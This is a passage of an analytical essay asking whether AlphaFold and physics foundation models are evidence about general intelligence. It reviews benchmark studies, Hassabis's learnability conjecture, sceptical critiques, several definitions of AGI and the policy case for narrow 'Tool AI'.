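Some features responded to similar parts of the flow in different simulations, such as one side of a boundary between fluid layers. But a feature could match across simulations at one moment and disappear soon afterwards, and similar whorls didn't consistently activate the same features. Walrus had trained on this kind of flow, so the inconsistency isn't due to unfamiliar data. Walrus may lack a stable representation of swirling, or the autoencoder may divide the representation in an unhelpful way.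 The study didn't test whether changing the features would change the predictions.

General image models have a clearer problem with physical extremes. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (Yao, Polesello and colleagues, 2026) introduced TC-Bench, which pairs satellite images of tropical cyclones with physical measurements. The researchers used linear probes on the frozen representations of models such as DINOv3 and CLIP to estimate the pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

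The probes worked fairly well for moderate storms but much less well below 980 hectopascals, where a clear eye becomes common. In intense storms, the effective number of dimensions in DINOv3's representations fell by about 60 per cent, and storms with different pressures had similar representations, much as atomic models lost distinctions between unfamiliar molecules. Wind and pressure estimates also became less consistent with each other. The mismatch between the expected and estimated variation of wind speed with latitude rose from about 20 to 55 per cent.

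Intense storms look alike, which makes their pressure harder to estimate from an image, but a network trained from scratch on the satellite images had lower errors for the same storms. The images therefore contain information that the general models' representations didn't make available. More flexible probes also didn't close the gap between moderate and intense storms. Yet the models did well on storms reported by a weather agency left out of the probe's training data. A model can therefore do well on new data when the physical conditions are familiar and still fail when they become extreme.

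### Physical laws as tables of numbers

Tabular foundation models predict missing entries in tables, usually after training on very large numbers of artificial tables. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on data generated from 316 physical equations. Each model received a table of examples and predicted new values without further training. The researchers found no physical laws in the models' listed real-world training data, and no detectable advantage from earlier exposure to the test data.

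TabPFN-3, the best of the four, beat six conventional methods in nearly every group of tests, even after the team had tuned those methods. It fit physical data well although it had trained only on artificial tables made from random networks of variables, and never on a physical law.

The models did much worse outside the range of the examples. Tenachi and colleagues gave them 200 exact measurements of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring whose swings gradually die away. All four fitted the motion within the time span measured. Beyond it, their average predictions flattened out within about half a cycle, although they settled near the oscillator's resting position. A model that had recognised the law governing the motion could have continued the swings.

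Tenachi and colleagues also looked for signs that the models used physical units. Suppose a pendulum's period depends only on its length L, its mass m and gravity g. The only way to combine these into a time is √(L/g), so the period must equal a constant times √(L/g). The mass drops out, and one measurement is enough to find the constant. For a model that exploited this structure, such problems should be much easier than expected from the number of columns. The team found no evidence that any model did this. The models received only numbers, without units, so they would have had to infer the structure from the data.

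Some models also overestimated their uncertainty when the data contained no noise. An 80 per cent prediction interval should contain the true value 80 per cent of the time. With noisy data, the models' intervals came close to this. With noiseless data, the intervals of the two TabPFN models were much too wide, containing the true value nearly 100 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the artificial tables used to train them add noise to every variable. However, another model trained on such tables had a milder version of the problem, so this may not be the whole explanation.

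### Which changes the studies tested

The results for Walrus and those of Chu and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams changed different things.

| Test | Main change from the training data | Data used for adaptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus, laboratory tank | Starting disturbances, liquids, measurement noise | Ten slices of one simulation | Late growth in the right range |
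| Walrus, stable density gradient | Effect of buoyancy on mixing | Three simulations without the gradient | Right tendency, but too weak |
| Five architectures | Frame spacing and starting field | Hundreds of simulations per system | Largest errors at new frame spacings |
| Airfoils | Shape, with or without new flow physics | 1,000 simulations or more | Benefit shrinks as data increase |

If Mukhopadhyay and colleagues are right about the laboratory experiments, the change to the starting disturbance mattered most for growth. Chu and colleagues also found that models usually handled unfamiliar starting fields fairly well. The models did worst when the time between frames changed, which the Walrus study didn't set out to test.

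The amount of data also differed. Chu and colleagues had 200 training simulations for each of three levels of starting complexity, enough for a network to learn a good deal from scratch. Walrus had only one to three simulations of the new instability. In the airfoil study, pretraining helped less as the amount of new data increased, so it may have helped Walrus more because there was so little new data. But even with 1,000 airfoil simulations, pretraining still helped about as much as having three times the data, so the amount of data alone is unlikely to explain why pretraining did harm in some of Chu and colleagues' comparisons.

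The two teams also measured success differently. One used the growth coefficient, which summarises the thickness of the whole mixed layer, so a forecast can get it right while putting individual plumes in the wrong places. Chu and colleagues compared predictions with the true values at every point, so a misplaced plume would have counted as an error.

Pretraining on related systems doesn't always help, even when data on the new system is scarce. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, pretraining on related equations was already harmful with two simulations of the new system, whereas in *RD-JEPA* it still helped with ten. The studies used different networks, training objectives and equations, so it's unclear which of these caused the different results.

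## The case that protein structure prediction is evidence about general intelligence

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, claims that AlphaFold's success reveals how much of nature an ordinary computer can learn, and that AGI will need a model of the physical world. Either claim could make AlphaFold relevant to general intelligence, but the two rest on different evidence. Hassabis doesn't claim that AlphaFold itself is generally intelligent.

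### The learnability conjecture

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". An algorithm is efficient, in the technical sense, if it runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

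Hassabis has since put the idea more cautiously. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he explained that Nobel lectures are supposed to be a little provocative. The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* quotes him calling the conjecture "one potential idea". In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he suggests only that most natural systems may be learnable.

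His reasoning, pieced together from the lecture and the interviews, is roughly this:

1. Natural systems that persist have survived some kind of selection, so they have structure.
2. If a system has structure, a neural network can learn a model of it, and the model can guide a search through a space too large to search exhaustively.
3. AlphaFold did this for proteins.
4. Other natural systems have also persisted through selection, so classical algorithms should be able to learn them too.

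The argument starts from an idea Hassabis sometimes calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and the orbits of the planets have lasted for billions of years. None of these is random, so there should be a pattern to learn.

Hassabis's model for guided search is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, so there are 250¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways to play the next ten moves. If a network has learned to pick out the five most plausible moves each time, only 5¹⁰ sequences remain, or just under ten million. Hassabis thinks proteins are similar. They fold quickly despite the vast number of possible shapes that Levinthal pointed out, so he thinks something about the energy landscape must guide them, and that a network can learn it.

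He looks for three things in a problem before applying current AI methods to it:

- a vast space of possible combinations
- a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a molecule
- plenty of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator that can generate them (ideally both)

Go meets all three conditions, because its rules serve as a perfect simulator. For proteins, the Protein Data Bank supplied the data. But the conjecture covers far more than the problems that meet these conditions. For example, Hassabis hopes to model a whole yeast cell, and there is no comparable archive of everything that happens inside one.

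### What Hassabis says is still missing

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, which is stricter than definitions that require only most of them. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz's interview with him that month, he listed continual learning, better memory and long-term planning among the missing capabilities, and thought that adding them would probably take one or two more breakthroughs.

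He also wants to see a kind of creativity that AlphaFold lacks. AlphaFold solved a problem that people had posed, but he thinks the hardest part of science is asking the right question. Hassabis and Manyika describe a possible test, which is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system wouldn't pass this test by solving famous open problems, however hard.

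In a 2026 conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis called AlphaFold a "specialized hybrid system". He said he would have preferred researchers to develop AGI slowly, in something like the CERN physics laboratory, while society benefited from more specialised systems like AlphaFold. That plan makes sense only if people can build such systems without first building AGI.

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years when asked in January 2026, and in two or three years by October. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes the change partly to progress with autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. AlphaFold is therefore not the main reason for his shorter forecast.

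### Does general intelligence need a model of the physical world?

The other argument is that AGI needs a world model. An intelligent system has to plan, and to plan in the physical world it must predict the results of its actions. If this is right, learning a model of the physical world from data is progress towards AGI.

Hassabis bases his version of the case largely on Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said he was struck by its videos of liquids squeezed out of hydraulic presses, because he used to program such physics by hand for computer games. He thinks Veo has learned an intuitive physics, closer to a child's grasp of how things behave than to a physicist's equations. He had expected an AI system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn this, but watching videos seemed to be enough. He told Kantrowitz that a world model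 is essential for AGI because it would let a system plan over long periods and let a robot imagine many ways of completing a task.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also wants AI systems to have world models, and left Meta to build them at AMI Labs. IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a speech in Seoul, describes his argument that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He argues that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He wants systems that learn physical laws and causal relationships and can predict the results of actions.

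LeCun and Hassabis disagree about language models. LeCun considers them a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that large foundation models will certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only question is whether they will be the whole of it. He expects Google's language, image and video models to merge eventually. Fortune, however, wrote that both men had said language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

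LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about the goal. In December 2025, LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS", and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that humans aren't truly general, and that AI should aim to learn to outperform people at anything important they do. Hassabis accepts that every finite system must specialise to some extent, but he considers the brain general because minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent science.

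AlphaFold gives the world-model argument little support. Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot, and the model doesn't predict how a protein moves or how it would respond to being pushed. The closest a user can come to testing an action is to change the protein's chemistry. When researchers did this to fill the pocket where a molecule binds, AlphaFold 3 often still predicted that the molecule would be there. LeCun's case for world models doesn't depend on AlphaFold.

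Video models are closer to what both men have in mind, but a video that looks right isn't strong evidence of a usable world model. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but failed to predict the forces on them from a few examples. A video model might likewise show water falling convincingly but not help a robot carry a glass.

Whether AGI needs a physical model also depends on how AGI is defined. Hassabis includes physical skills such as those of elite athletes, which a system could hardly have without a physical model. If AGI only has to do most cognitive tasks, a system might do well at mathematics, programming and writing with a rather poor model of the physical world.

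### How well AlphaFold fits the argument

AlphaFold fits the learnability argument less closely than AlphaGo does. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, whereas AlphaFold 2 computes a structure directly. AlphaFold 2 also learned from known structures instead of minimising free energy. These differences matter little for whether proteins are learnable, but they mean that AlphaFold depended on a large collection of correct answers, which exists for few natural systems.

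AlphaFold 2 can also find clues to a protein's shape by comparing the sequences of related proteins, which differ slightly but had to perform the same function. No comparable record exists for predicting the shapes of mountains or asteroids.

Evolution also favours sequences that fold reliably, which makes natural proteins easier to predict than arbitrary chains. Computer scientists have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in some very simplified models of proteins, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every sequence. Cells don't need to fold the hardest sequences, because a protein that took years to fold would be useless to them.

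This supports Hassabis's point about selection, but it also suggests where the models might fail. Co-folding models have done poorly on antibodies and unfamiliar drug-like molecules, which usually haven't evolved together with their binding partners. Scarce data could also explain these failures, so they don't show that success depends on selection.

### One learner for each pattern, or one for all

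Suppose the conjecture is true, and for every natural pattern there is some algorithm that can learn it efficiently. It doesn't follow that a single algorithm can learn them all. In symbols,

∀P ∃L (L learns P) does not imply ∃L ∀P (L learns P)

where P stands for any natural pattern and L for a learning algorithm. Every lock in a city may have a key without there being a master key.

AlphaFold shows at most that a model can learn one pattern in nature, the relation between a protein's sequence and its structure. Its designers built in assumptions about residue pairs and their distances that suit proteins but would not help predict the weather.

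In theory, a master program could combine many learners into one by running every possible learning program in parallel and keeping whichever predicted best on held-out data. If it gave each program of b bits a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the computing time, it would be about 2ᵇ times slower than the right learner for the pattern. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so the master program still counts as efficient in the technical sense. But for a learning program of just 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, the factor is about 10³⁰. A practical general learner would need assumptions that suit many natural systems at once, and AlphaFold's success can't show that such assumptions exist.

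A more direct argument from the conjecture to AGI might go through the brain, which is itself a natural system. If classical algorithms can model any natural pattern, they should be able to model the patterns in human thought. Hassabis comes close to this argument when he discusses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose results seemed to come from nowhere. He thinks a process lies behind even this kind of intuition, and that an AI system could in the limit model it. This argument doesn't need a universal learner, but the best evidence for it would come from language models, which train on what people have written, rather than from a system trained on proteins.

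### Chaotic systems

Hassabis names chaotic systems as a possible exception to the conjecture. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit Δ, after a time

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the initial error is a thousandth of the largest tolerable one, the forecast stays usable for about 20 days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise adds only about 20 more. A better learning algorithm can't remove this limit, because the information it would need isn't in the data.

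Even the orbits of the planets, one of Hassabis's examples of stable structure, are chaotic over long periods. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that a 15-metre error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years, so after a hundred million years it is as large as the distance to the Sun. The Earth will probably still have much the same orbit, but nobody can predict where it will be on that orbit.

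Someone who knows Newton's laws faces the same limit, and we wouldn't say Newton failed to model the solar system. A learner could discover the rule that takes a chaotic system from one moment to the next, or its long-run averages, without being able to predict its exact state far ahead. Chaos is a counterexample only if the "pattern" is the system's exact future path, which is probably not what Hassabis means.

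In the simplest cellular automata, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A learner that has observed all eight possible cases knows the rule completely. Yet for some of these automata, there is no known way to predict the distant future without simulating the steps in between. Hassabis thinks that simulating them step by step would probably be efficient enough, but that requires knowing the starting state, which we rarely do for a natural system.

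### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers appears to be one, since nobody has found an efficient classical method for recovering the primes from their product. Hassabis accepts that factoring may be beyond learning systems on classical computers, because there may be no pattern in the numbers to learn, and suggests it may need a quantum computer.

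But factoring does have a pattern, and quantum computers exploit it. If you divide successive powers of 2 by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is usually so large that no known classical method can find it in a reasonable time, although a large quantum computer could. This is a problem for the second premise, because a system can have structure that classical learners can't find.

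Cryptography provides counterexamples that involve learning directly. If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build functions that scramble their input with a secret key, so that no efficient learner can tell the outputs from random ones. The difficulty isn't a lack of data. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples that is enough to identify a rule:

m ≈ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

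Here N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, about 9,300 examples are enough that any key that fits them all will almost certainly predict at least 99 per cent of new outputs. But for a good cipher, finding such a key takes about as long as trying every key.

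A phone that runs such a cipher is a physical object, so on a literal reading it is a counterexample to the conjecture. Hassabis could reply that the phone isn't a natural pattern in the intended sense, since he has already suggested that the conjecture may not apply to man-made or abstract things. That reply is reasonable, because engineers design ciphers to have no exploitable regularities, which is quite different from how weathering shapes a mountain. But he would need to say in advance what counts as natural, or anyone could dismiss a failure by calling the system unnatural.

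Quantum systems are harder to exclude, because they are common in nature and some may be impossible to simulate efficiently on a classical computer. Hassabis points out that proteins are quantum systems too, yet AlphaFold approximates their structures. However, AlphaFold trained on structures that experimenters had already measured, so it learned from the results of quantum processes without having to simulate them. Its success is therefore weak evidence about systems for which we have no such measurements.

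He also suspects that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But he thinks that a massive amount of computation in advance, as in training, can make good approximate answers available quickly. Complexity theorists have studied an idealised version of this, in which a program receives precomputed advice for each input size. Most doubt that such advice would be enough to solve the hardest problems in NP quickly in every case. AlphaFold's success is consistent with this view, since it gives approximate answers for sequences that evolution has already filtered.

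### Making the conjecture testable

Almost no result could refute the conjecture as it stands. If a network fails to learn some natural system, a defender can say that a better algorithm exists, that there was too little data or that the system had no pattern. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he is working with colleagues on whether there should be a new class of problems that neural networks can solve and that correspond to natural systems. This would make the conjecture easier to refute if the class were defined independently of what networks turn out to learn, since a class that just contained whatever they had learned would make the conjecture true by definition.

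A testable version of the conjecture would also have to specify how the required data and computing time grow with the size of the system. A single success can't show this, but researchers could train the same kind of model on molecules, then on pairs of molecules and larger assemblies, and measure how much more data each step needs for the same accuracy. Exponential growth across many systems would count against the conjecture, even if each system could be learned with enough effort.

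The conjecture also depends on what "modelled" means. The formula for the number of examples assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson considers this assumption the most serious drawback of the theory behind the formula. He writes that the theory describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike anything yet observed. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he says that science looks for explanations with "reach", which still work in situations such as the Sun suddenly disappearing. AlphaFold works for natural proteins similar to those it was trained on, but the mutation experiments suggest that it lacks reach. The conjecture would be much more relevant to general intelligence if "modelled" required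 reach.

Researchers could also test the role of selection directly by comparing a learner's performance on natural proteins and on laboratory-made random chains that happen to fold. They would choose the learner and computing budget in advance, use equal amounts of data for both groups, and exclude evolutionary alignments. If persistence through selection makes nature learnable, the learner should need fewer examples for the natural proteins.

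## The case that a narrow scientific success says little about general intelligence

You could accept Hassabis's conjecture that nature is learnable and still doubt that AlphaFold has much to do with AGI. Sceptics argue that a skill is evidence of general ability only if the system used general ability to acquire it. People do this when they learn chess, using the same mind that learns languages and finds its way around a city. DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures and trained it only on proteins, so its skill doesn't imply that it could learn anything else.

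### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives examples of people describing a success on one task as a step towards something much larger. The examples include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, IBM's Watson system, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and discussed again in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The fallacy is to suppose that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

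A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the Moon, but climbing taller trees will never get it there. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that kept stopping AI researchers, and Mitchell agrees.

Mitchell also explains why some successes look more significant than they are. We tend to judge a task by how hard it is for us, but different tasks are hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder for a machine. Experts failed to solve protein structure prediction for fifty years, but people have no natural aptitude for it, so we can infer little from their failure about how much intelligence the task requires.

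Dreyfus warns against assuming that a narrow success is progress toward general intelligence, but he doesn't prove that any particular success isn't. GPT-3 is an awkward example for Mitchell, because OpenAI developed its later general-purpose models from the same approach. Unlike Deep Blue, a single trained GPT-3 model could attempt translation, arithmetic and many other tasks from a description or a few examples. AlphaFold is more like Deep Blue, since it can only predict molecular structures.

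### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. He treats skill as only the product of this process. His main example is chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which is true when people play. Deep Blue, however, won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and its builders learned little about human thought. Chollet concludes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

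He argues that designers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that gives each new input the answer stored for the most similar old one. With enough stored examples, it could master any video game without getting better at anything else. Škrinjar and colleagues used a lookup of this kind when they copied poses from similar training complexes, and it placed ligands nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes.

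Chollet's full definition averages over many tasks and training histories. Roughly, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

All the terms except skill refer to the solution, the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured as a multiple of the solution's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that you couldn't work out from the untrained system together with the simplest program that fits the training data.

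Suppose the solution for protein structures were 1,000 bits long, though a real one would be far longer. Learner A starts with 600 of those bits. It has to see much of the remaining information more than once, so it needs 1,400 bits of experience. Relative to the solution's length, its priors and experience add up to 0.6 + 1.4 = 2. Learner B starts with 200 bits and needs 800 bits of experience, for a total of 1. If both reach the same skill and face the same generalisation difficulty, a contest like CASP would score them equally, but B is twice as intelligent by this measure.

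Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. But earlier experiments give a rough idea of what AlphaFold's skill depends on.

### Where AlphaFold's skill came from

| Source | What it supplied | Effect of reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | Pair table, triangle updates, rigid residues | AlphaFold 3 dropped the rigid residues and was slightly more accurate |
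| Solved structures | Training examples | The same design did nearly as well with 10,000 structures as with over 100,000 |
| Evolution | An alignment for every protein | AlphaFold 3's average TM-score fell from 0.94 to 0.54 without alignments |

All three took a great deal of earlier work. Even at one month each, the protein structures that experimenters had solved by 2021 would have taken more than 8,000 years of laboratory time. King traces the alignments to the 1990s and 2000s, when biologists built sequence databases and statistical methods for comparing proteins, and credits this work with directly enabling AlphaFold.

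AlphaFold seems to depend most on evolutionary data. Its design needs surprisingly few protein structures for training, but the network also receives a new alignment of related sequences for each protein it predicts, so much of the information it needs about an unfamiliar protein is in the input. A fair estimate of its learning efficiency would have to count that information too.

AlphaFold 2's rivals at CASP14 could also use the public archive and evolutionary correlations, though, so data can't explain its lead, which probably came mostly from the network's design, training methods and computing power. Chollet would give DeepMind's researchers much of the credit. In his terms, the trained network is a "skill program", and any intelligence lies in the process that produced it.

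The training procedure is part of that process and deserves some of the credit, since no researcher wrote the rules the network uses to turn a sequence alignment into a protein's shape. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent. The test is whether the same procedure can master very different tasks without much new design or data. DeepMind extended AlphaFold to RNA and small molecules only after redesigning large parts of it, and its RNA predictions remained weak.

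Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as one useful option among many, and it may be too strict as a test for AGI. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they would probably also score badly on learning efficiency, yet they can do a wide range of tasks. If AGI requires only breadth and competence, a system could qualify even if it learned inefficiently.

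### How definitions of AGI classify AlphaFold

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, propose a scale called Levels of AGI that rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, which for a general system must include learning new skills. The table shows some of their examples.

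| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
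| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

"Levels of AGI" gives AlphaFold its highest performance rating, but classifies it as narrow AI. It placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of AGI because ChatGPT could do many things, most of them not very well. Improving AlphaFold's accuracy would not make it a general system.

Superhuman performance is also less impressive when people are bad at the task. A calculator outperforms everyone at long division, and Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "Non-AI". Experts could hardly predict protein structures from sequences, so beating them doesn't require anything like human intelligence.

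AlphaFold would get even less credit under more recent definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities equally, including reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and leaves out specialised professional know-how. One sample question asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. AlphaFold can't read the question and would probably score zero overall. The older models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27 and 57 per cent.

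*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, lists ten abilities, including attention, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the system's rank for each ability instead of a single total. It treats performance below the human median on even one ability as a significant weakness. AlphaFold couldn't take most of these tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about definitions based on human psychological tests, which require parity with people across the whole range of abilities.

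Burnell and colleagues would test each system together with its built-in tools. A language model that could run AlphaFold might therefore get credit for solving a protein problem, even though AlphaFold alone would fail nearly every test.

AlphaFold isn't AGI under any of these definitions. Whether its success makes AGI more likely is a separate question, which depends on whether the methods behind it would also work in a general system.

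### How much the shared methods prove

As Mitchell notes, deep neural networks power both chatbots and protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 and most language models also use attention, a mechanism that calculates how much each part of the input should influence the others. Both learn their own representations, and AlphaFold 2 learns partly by filling in hidden parts of its data, as many language models do. The comparison with the monkey doesn't fit this case well, because rockets don't use the techniques of tree-climbing, whereas researchers build general-purpose systems from some of the same components as AlphaFold.

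The strength of this evidence depends on how likely AlphaFold's success would have been if these methods could never lead to AGI. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(success if the methods can lead to AGI) / P(success if they can't)

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the methods can lead to AGI. You estimate that AlphaFold had a 60 per cent chance of success if they can and a 50 per cent chance if they can't, because its specialised design and evolutionary data would have helped either way. The ratio of those chances is 1.2, so AlphaFold's success raises your probability from 50 to about 55 per cent. Suppose instead that a general-purpose network with no parts designed for proteins had achieved the same result. If you gave that a 60 per cent chance if the methods can lead to AGI but only 10 per cent if they can't, your probability would rise to about 86 per cent.

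These numbers are invented, but the first case is closer to AlphaFold 2, so its success should shift our expectations only a little. AlphaFold 3 is slightly stronger evidence because DeepMind replaced some of the specialised parts with more general ones without losing accuracy. But it still has a table of pairs and relies heavily on alignments. If later predictors matched its accuracy without either, the case for general methods would be much stronger.

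AlphaFold provides even less evidence that very large training runs lead to general intelligence. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Anyone who expects more computing power to produce AGI has to rely mainly on evidence from language models.

Google DeepMind's own safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cites AlphaFold, along with chess and Go programs, as evidence that AI can outperform the best people at particular tasks. For the trend towards general systems, it cites OpenAI's o1 language model instead. AlphaFold is good evidence that human ability isn't a natural limit for machines, which has some bearing on AGI, but it doesn't show that one machine can exceed people at everything.

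### The argument for narrow tools

Hassabis recalls in McDowell that DeepMind originally planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, but AlphaFold arrived before anyone had solved intelligence. Some critics of the race to build AGI see successes like this as a reason to stop pursuing it. They agree with the sceptics that AlphaFold isn't general, and conclude that society can have large scientific benefits without general systems.

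The most detailed case comes from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI would match or exceed the best people in all three. He wants governments to prevent companies from building such systems and to encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control. He thinks these tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI. Biologists and doctors already know how to do research, so he would give them better tools instead of replacing them.

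Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute, makes the same argument. In a 2025 talk in Lisbon, he gave AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples of useful systems with only one or two of the three properties, according to Web Summit's summary, *The 95% AI*. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer to find without AGI, but he thinks waiting is the safer mistake. If AGI turns out to offer benefits that tools can't, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe may be irreversible. Emilia Javorsky, also of the Future of Life Institute, questions how much doing without AGI would delay cures. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that the promise of a cure from superintelligent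 AI doesn't stand up to scrutiny.

AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can produce a large scientific benefit. It doesn't show that narrow systems could produce nearly all the benefits people hope to get from AGI, because few other problems come with such helpful data. If one narrow success is weak evidence about general intelligence, it is also weak evidence about what other narrow tools could achieve.

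The best reply to Aguirre and Tegmark is that general agents now do scientific work too. King describes systems based on language models that search the literature, propose hypotheses, write code and help run experiments. If general agents can speed up the whole research process, giving them up would slow science much more than the example of AlphaFold suggests. It may also be hard to get their benefits without the danger, because an agent that can take over many of a scientist's tasks may be able to replace people in many other jobs.

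This reply is strong against anyone who wants only narrow systems, but Aguirre would also allow general systems that answer questions without taking action, and general systems that don't exceed human ability. He would let people combine several limited systems into a more capable one if they could monitor how the parts worked together. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), he also argued for legal liability and limits on access. A general research assistant could be acceptable under his proposal if scientists made the important decisions.

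The boundary may be hard to enforce. Aguirre concedes that greatly strengthening one of the three properties in a system tends to strengthen the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Narrow systems can be dangerous too. He suggests stricter regulation for an expert virology system, even if it could do nothing else and never acted independently.

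## Whether ability passes between narrow scientific models and general-purpose ones

If learning how matter behaves is a step towards general intelligence, training on proteins or physical simulations should make a model better at other tasks, such as reasoning or language. Sceptics think AlphaFold's skill comes mostly from its design and evolutionary data, in which case the same training should improve little outside molecular biology. Hassabis's argument doesn't strictly require transfer to other tasks, because he treats a world model as one component of AGI, but such transfer would be the clearest sign that narrow scientific training builds general ability.

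Ability could also pass from general models to narrow ones. Each direction needs its own test because, for example, the text that general models train on includes thousands of papers about proteins, whereas protein sequences include nothing about English.

### Measuring transfer as saved data

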